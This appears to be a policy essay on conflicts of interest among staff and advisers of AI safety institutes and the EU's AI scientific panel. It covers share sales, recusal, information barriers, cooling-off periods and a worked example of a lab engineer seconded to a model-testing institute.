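Recusal preserves more expertise than a ban on a whole subject, because the person withdraws only when a conflict comes up. But it may not satisfy anyone outside the office. Matt Clifford, who helped build the taskforce that became AISI, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk science. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. ARIA was a paying customer of Anthropic, and he planned to keep both jobs.

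According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026), the department responsible for ARIA had reviewed the arrangement beforehand and agreed that Clifford would step back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives handled ARIA's dealings with the company behind an ethical wall, with outside lawyers, and that Clifford could not see them.

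Five days after starting at Anthropic, Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA. Nobody accused him of doing anything improper, but Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had called the overlap a clear conflict of interest, and the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford said he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

The safeguards were reasonable for ARIA's contract. The agency funds work ranging from neurotechnology to climate science, so Clifford could have avoided its business with Anthropic and still done most of his job. But recusal at ARIA did not limit what he did at Anthropic, where he would be talking to governments for the company while holding a senior public post in one of them. Recusal also left the department without a ready alternative when the plan collapsed. The department asked him to stay until November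 6, under safeguards much like those MPs had just rejected, while it looked for a successor.

Onwurah asked to see the department's conflict assessments. If the department had published them before Clifford took the job, MPs could have objected then, and he could have chosen between the posts without a public row.

### Ian Hogarth's shares

Ian Hogarth had a more direct financial conflict when he became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, in June 2023. He was a technology investor with stakes in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera, all directly within the taskforce's scope. Under an agreement with the top civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which later published the main terms, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although the department considered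 it out of scope.

Hogarth sold his shares at prices calculated as of the date he became chair, not the date of each sale. The department said this was to prevent him from benefiting economically from anything that happened after his appointment. Shares in private companies can take months to sell, during which a chair could raise their value, perhaps by praising a company's safety work or helping it win a government contract. The fixed price meant he could not profit from doing so. If it also applied when a company's value fell, he had no financial reason to protect the company from bad news either.

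This promise was costly. According to The Star, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of mid-2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. A $100,000 stake at the lower valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the higher one, less any dilution from new shares. The department hasn't said how large Hogarth's stake was. He called the decision "expensive" and pointed out that he has a mortgage.

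The gain Hogarth gave up went to whoever bought his shares. They paid a June 2023 price for shares that may already have been worth more, and the department's account doesn't identify the buyers or say when the sales took place. There is no sign of anything wrong with Hogarth's sales, but another official could use the same method to do a favour for a friend or business partner. A standard agreement should require either that the buyer have no connection to the official or that the difference between the old price and the market price go to the Treasury.

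Hogarth handled his Stability AI shares differently, apparently keeping them but arranging to make no personal gain from them. The department doesn't explain how. If he pledged the proceeds to charity, his position would be much like Dustin Moskovitz's with Anthropic.

Selling shares has a great advantage over recusal for an institute, because it doesn't limit what the person can do. After the sale, Hogarth could still use his knowledge of Anthropic at AISI. He also agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions about companies in which he still had a financial interest. This would not have covered a decision about whose model to test next, since that isn't procurement. For such decisions, the agreement relied on his not holding relevant shares.

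### What his work at Plural left open

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, and continued his normal business there. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions to invest in or divest from companies directly within AISI's scope. He also agreed to give up any direct economic interest in those companies, except as "a minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle", meaning a small investor in a fund that others run.

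The effect of these limits depends heavily on which companies are directly in scope. Hogarth was a director of Oriole Networks, which develops optical networking for AI data centres. AISI doesn't test networking equipment, so the company was probably out of scope, but it stands to gain if AI companies keep building larger data centres. Someone who had seen unpublished tests showing that the next models were far better at useful work would know more about future demand for data centres than other investors.

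The agreement barred Hogarth from sharing non-public information from AISI with outside interests. Even if he complied fully, what he had learned could still affect which start-ups he wanted to back. There is no evidence that it did, but this would be very hard for anyone to check, including Hogarth.

The scope of a government body's work can also change after an agreement is signed. The taskforce began with foundation models, and AISI now also works on hacking, weapons and manipulation. A security start-up that officials cleared in 2023 might have an interest in AISI's results three years later. The department could have asked for an updated list of Plural's investments each time AISI took on a new subject.

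A ban on outside work would have closed these gaps, but AISI might have had to find another chair. Allowing outside work was a defensible compromise for a chair who sets direction and recruits people, but it would be a poor one for a researcher who works with unreleased models every day and learns far more that would interest an investor.

### The EU's rule on current ties

The European Union is stricter about outside work and more flexible about shares. Its scientific panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can alert it to serious risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires each member to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider during the two-year term if the relationship could affect their independence. The rule covers providers of any AI system, so a venture capitalist with several AI directorships might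 well fail it.

Earlier jobs and current investments don't automatically disqualify applicants. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, and any investment of more than €10,000 in a company active in the field. Officials then decide whether there is a conflict of interest. They can reject the applicant, or appoint them but keep them out of certain discussions, votes or drafting work. The Commission publishes the declarations.

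Former lab employees can therefore join. The European Commission lists Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both once worked at OpenAI, among the members. An expert with €50,000 of Nvidia shares might also be able to join if officials thought restricting the expert's work on certain tasks would be enough.

The Commission's 2024 draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the final version narrowed this to independence from AI providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties opposed leaving conflicts to officials' judgement. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, it argued that the Commission could not "actively manage" the conflicts because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics. It also warned that companies would successfully challenge decisions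 in court if the panel was not objectively impartial.

The legal argument is serious, because a company facing a large fine will look for any weakness in how the regulator reached its decision. However, the broader the Council's complaint about academia, the less a ban would help. If industry money has reached most of the field, a rule against every possible conflict would exclude much of it.

### Information barriers

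The EU also limits who sees companies' confidential information. Panel members who want such information about a model need the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can refuse the request. If it agrees, the information goes only to the members working on that task, normally a lead author and two contributors, who must first explain how they will keep it safe. On a panel of 60, that could leave 57 members without access.

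Such a barrier would hinder a testing institute more than it does an advisory panel, because testers learn by comparing models. If one team finds a way past Lab C's safeguards that also works on Lab D's model, and the two teams may not talk, the second could spend weeks rediscovering it. The institute could let a few permanent staff without lab ties see everything and pass useful attacks from one team to the other, without naming the lab or describing its safeguards.

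Access controls can stop someone from opening a file and can record who copied it, but they can't erase what a person remembers. A new employer may press for that information, as the leaks from the American audit regulator to KPMG showed. An institute can make it less useful by replacing part of its test set every few months and writing some questions only after a lab has submitted its model. A former tester could then tell the lab roughly what to expect, but couldn't give it the answers to the new questions.

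### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period for new recruits temporarily keeps them off cases involving their old employer. The US impartiality rules normally do this for a year, during which an ordinary tester can work on other labs' models. A longer ban would waste much of what the recruit knows, since detailed knowledge of how one lab trained its models in 2026 may be out of date by 2028.

Britain has detailed rules on the jobs officials take after leaving government. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave, and normally to more junior ones for one year. All but the most senior need permission for a new job only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had "access to commercially sensitive information of competitors" of the new employer. An AISI tester who had seen the details of OpenAI's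 safeguards would therefore have to apply for permission before joining Anthropic.

The department can then impose a waiting period of up to two years, forbid lobbying, or bar the person from part of the new employer's business. It can also consider paying them while they wait. The rules allow strict limits, but the published decisions on two people who went to Anthropic are fairly mild.

Daisy McGregor was a deputy director for international AI policy at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department. She left on February 28, 2025 and joined Anthropic's policy division 18 days later. According to DSIT's list of decisions on such moves, she had to avoid dealing with the British government for three months. For a year she could not lobby for contracts or funding, or for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular. But the conditions let her work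 on the government's agreement with Anthropic, and on anything else where the two sides' interests were "aligned". That exception is very wide, since a company can nearly always present what it wants as good for Britain.

James Lowe, the department's head of AI engineering, left on December 1, 2025 and started at Anthropic the next day as a member of technical staff. He faced no waiting period or lobbying ban. While still a civil servant, he had to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve Anthropic, and he may not use privileged information from his government work. A technical employee probably won't lobby, so the lack of a lobbying ban matters little. The remaining safeguard is his promise not to use privileged information, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

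Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) set a stricter condition when one of its lawyers moved to another public body, the new football regulator. It barred him for two years from working on any matter he had been involved with, or anything closely related, unless the CMA agreed. It's odd that an engineer who joined an AI company faced a lighter restriction, although lawyers are used to such limits and a legal case is easier to define than a technical subject.

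The department's list for 2025 does not identify anyone as AISI staff. Some may still have left for labs without appearing on it, because departments have to publish only decisions about senior people, and most testers are more junior. In the United States, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. American law restricts some contacts between former officials and their old agencies, but agencies, unlike British departments, don't publish a list of conditions for each move.

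A separate committee, Acoba, reviewed new jobs for politicians and their advisers. It approved Rishi Sunak's post as a senior adviser to Anthropic with several conditions, including a limit on the role. Acoba (2025) also attached conditions to a job at the company for Liam Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff. The committee's former chair, Eric Pickles, called it "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The government has since abolished it and given part of its work to the Civil Service Commission. In September the Commission (2026) published its first audit of how departments apply the rules to staff below the most senior levels, who include most AI testers.

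The rules also seem not to cover secondees from industry. They mention civil servants on secondment to other organisations, but not people on secondment to the civil service. An engineer on loan to AISI would be subject only to the limits in her secondment agreement, as the accounting firms' secondees to the Treasury were.

By contrast, company employees on the Pentagon's exchange no longer face a cooling-off rule. Until recently, they came under section 207 of the federal criminal code, which restricts former officials' contacts with the government, but Congress exempted them in the defence act for 2026. The Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an engineer who would previously have been barred for one to two years from communicating with her old government office. She can now "immediately and freely communicate" with her former colleagues as soon as she returns to her company.

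The department argues that the old restriction caused many top experts to decline, but the fact sheet gives no figures. The department also counts the engineer's "invaluable insights and relationships" as a benefit to her company. Margaret Hodge complained about the same benefit when KPMG's adviser returned to the firm from the Treasury. The change applies only to this exchange, so CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, could not use it to borrow staff from a lab.

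### A twelve-month posting, worked through

In this invented case, a government institute tests models from five frontier labs, A to E. It offers a 12-month posting to an engineer at Lab A, who wants to return to the lab afterwards. Lab A's main investor is a technology company that owns Lab B. The engineer has £200,000 of vested shares in Lab A and £400,000 of unvested shares.

The institute should pay her whole salary, say £130,000, and Lab A should pay nothing. She will earn much less than before, but it will be clear which employer she is working for that year.

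She sells the vested shares to an unconnected buyer at the price on her first day. Lab A replaces the unvested shares with a promise of £400,000 in cash, with each payment due a year later than originally scheduled. Because both amounts are fixed, she gains nothing if a damning report on Lab C raises Lab A's value by 5 percent. If she had kept all her shares, she would gain £30,000.

She would still have £400,000 waiting at Lab A, so she can't test its models. She also doesn't test Lab B's models, because a bad result could hurt the company that finances her employer. She can test models from the other three labs, C, D and E, but she can take part in only three of the ten possible comparisons between two labs' models.

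The exclusions also create a new problem, because the three remaining labs all compete with the employer she is going back to, and their secrets are the ones it would most like to have. She should therefore test their models only by sending prompts and reading the answers, without seeing how the labs built their safeguards, how they trained the models or what other teams have found. The institute loses some of the benefit of her experience this way, because she could often find a weakness faster if she knew the design.

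The institute should tell Labs C, D and E about her before she starts. It shouldn't let them choose their testers, but if access is voluntary, the institute can't stop Lab C from holding back a model because of her. She could then test only the models from Labs D and E, and the institute might reasonably decide that she wasn't worth the trouble.

She designs and runs tests, but she doesn't rate how dangerous the results are. A permanent colleague who has never worked for a lab repeats one in five of her tests without seeing her conclusions. If she runs 200 tests in the year, the colleague repeats 40. That should be enough to show whether she often gives up too early, but not enough to detect a slight bias. Another colleague writes the final assessment.

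A month before she leaves, she loses access to the institute's unpublished tests. She can return to her old job, but for a year she may not speak for Lab A to the institute or help prepare its models for the institute's tests. Lab A also signs these terms, and if it breaks them, it can't send anyone else. Before Lab A submits its next model, the institute replaces the tests she worked on.

### When to hire instead

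How many models the engineer can test depends mainly on what she owns and whether she is going back:

| Arrangement | Labs whose models she may test | Number open |
|---|---|---|
| On loan, keeps her Lab A shares | None, since a rival's bad result could raise the value of her shares | 0 of 5 |
| On loan, value of her shares fixed | C, D and E | 3 of 5 |
| Hired outright, shares sold, first year | B, C, D and E | 4 of 5 |
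| Hired outright, after the first year | All | 5 of 5 |

If she resigns and sells her shares, she no longer has a reason to care about Lab A's investor, so she can work on Lab B's models immediately and on Lab A's after a year. She could cover four labs in the first year and all five in each of the next two, for 14 of a possible 15 lab-years. Three engineers loaned one after another over the same period, each excluded from two labs, would cover only nine. Each would also need a new agreement and a new set of tests.

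A resignation also makes it easier to show her confidential material, because no competitor is holding a job open for her, though she might still join another lab later. An institute should hire outright for any post that involves rating how dangerous models are, reading about labs' safeguards or leading a team. A loan makes more sense for someone who will build testing software, set up a computing cluster or teach the permanent staff how labs train their models. They can be useful within months and don't need to see much that a rival would want.

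The Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* finds that agencies gain knowledge and recruits from exchanges with companies, but need a clear strategy and "a significant management effort" to avoid conflicts of interest and other problems. A small institute should not take a secondee unless it can spare a permanent colleague to check their work.

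The drawback of hiring the engineer is that she would forfeit £400,000 of unvested shares, almost three years' pay at the top ordinary AISI salary of £145,000.

### Would anyone still take the job?

Kupor and the Pentagon both argue that strict rules drive away the people the government needs. High pay in AI makes that plausible, and it's probably true of some rules. Requiring people to give up unvested shares in effect fines them for entering public service. A two-year ban on working for any AI lab would be worse, since a specialist would have to leave her field.

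But governments have recruited good people on demanding terms, including Hogarth and the many AISI staff who left better-paid jobs at AI companies. The European Commission filled all 60 places on its panel under the rule against current ties to AI companies, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

None of these examples settles whether ethics rules deter candidates. AISI's recruits accepted low pay, but the institute doesn't publish whether they also had to sell their shares. Most members of the EU panel are academics who advise part-time and can keep their main jobs, while an engineer at a frontier lab would have to resign to join. No government seems to have published how many candidates turned down a post because of the ethics rules, which would be the best test of the objection.

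The rules also differ greatly in how much they burden a recruit. She loses nothing if a colleague repeats one test in five. If she sells her shares at a fixed price, she gives up only the future gain, which many people would accept for a year or two of interesting work. A waiting period before the next job is expensive if she has to live on savings, but the government can pay for it. If ten of AISI's technical staff left for labs every year and AISI paid each of them £65,000 to wait six months, it would spend £650,000 a year, or about 1 percent of its budget. Labs would have to hold the jobs open, and most probably would, since they compete so hard for these people.
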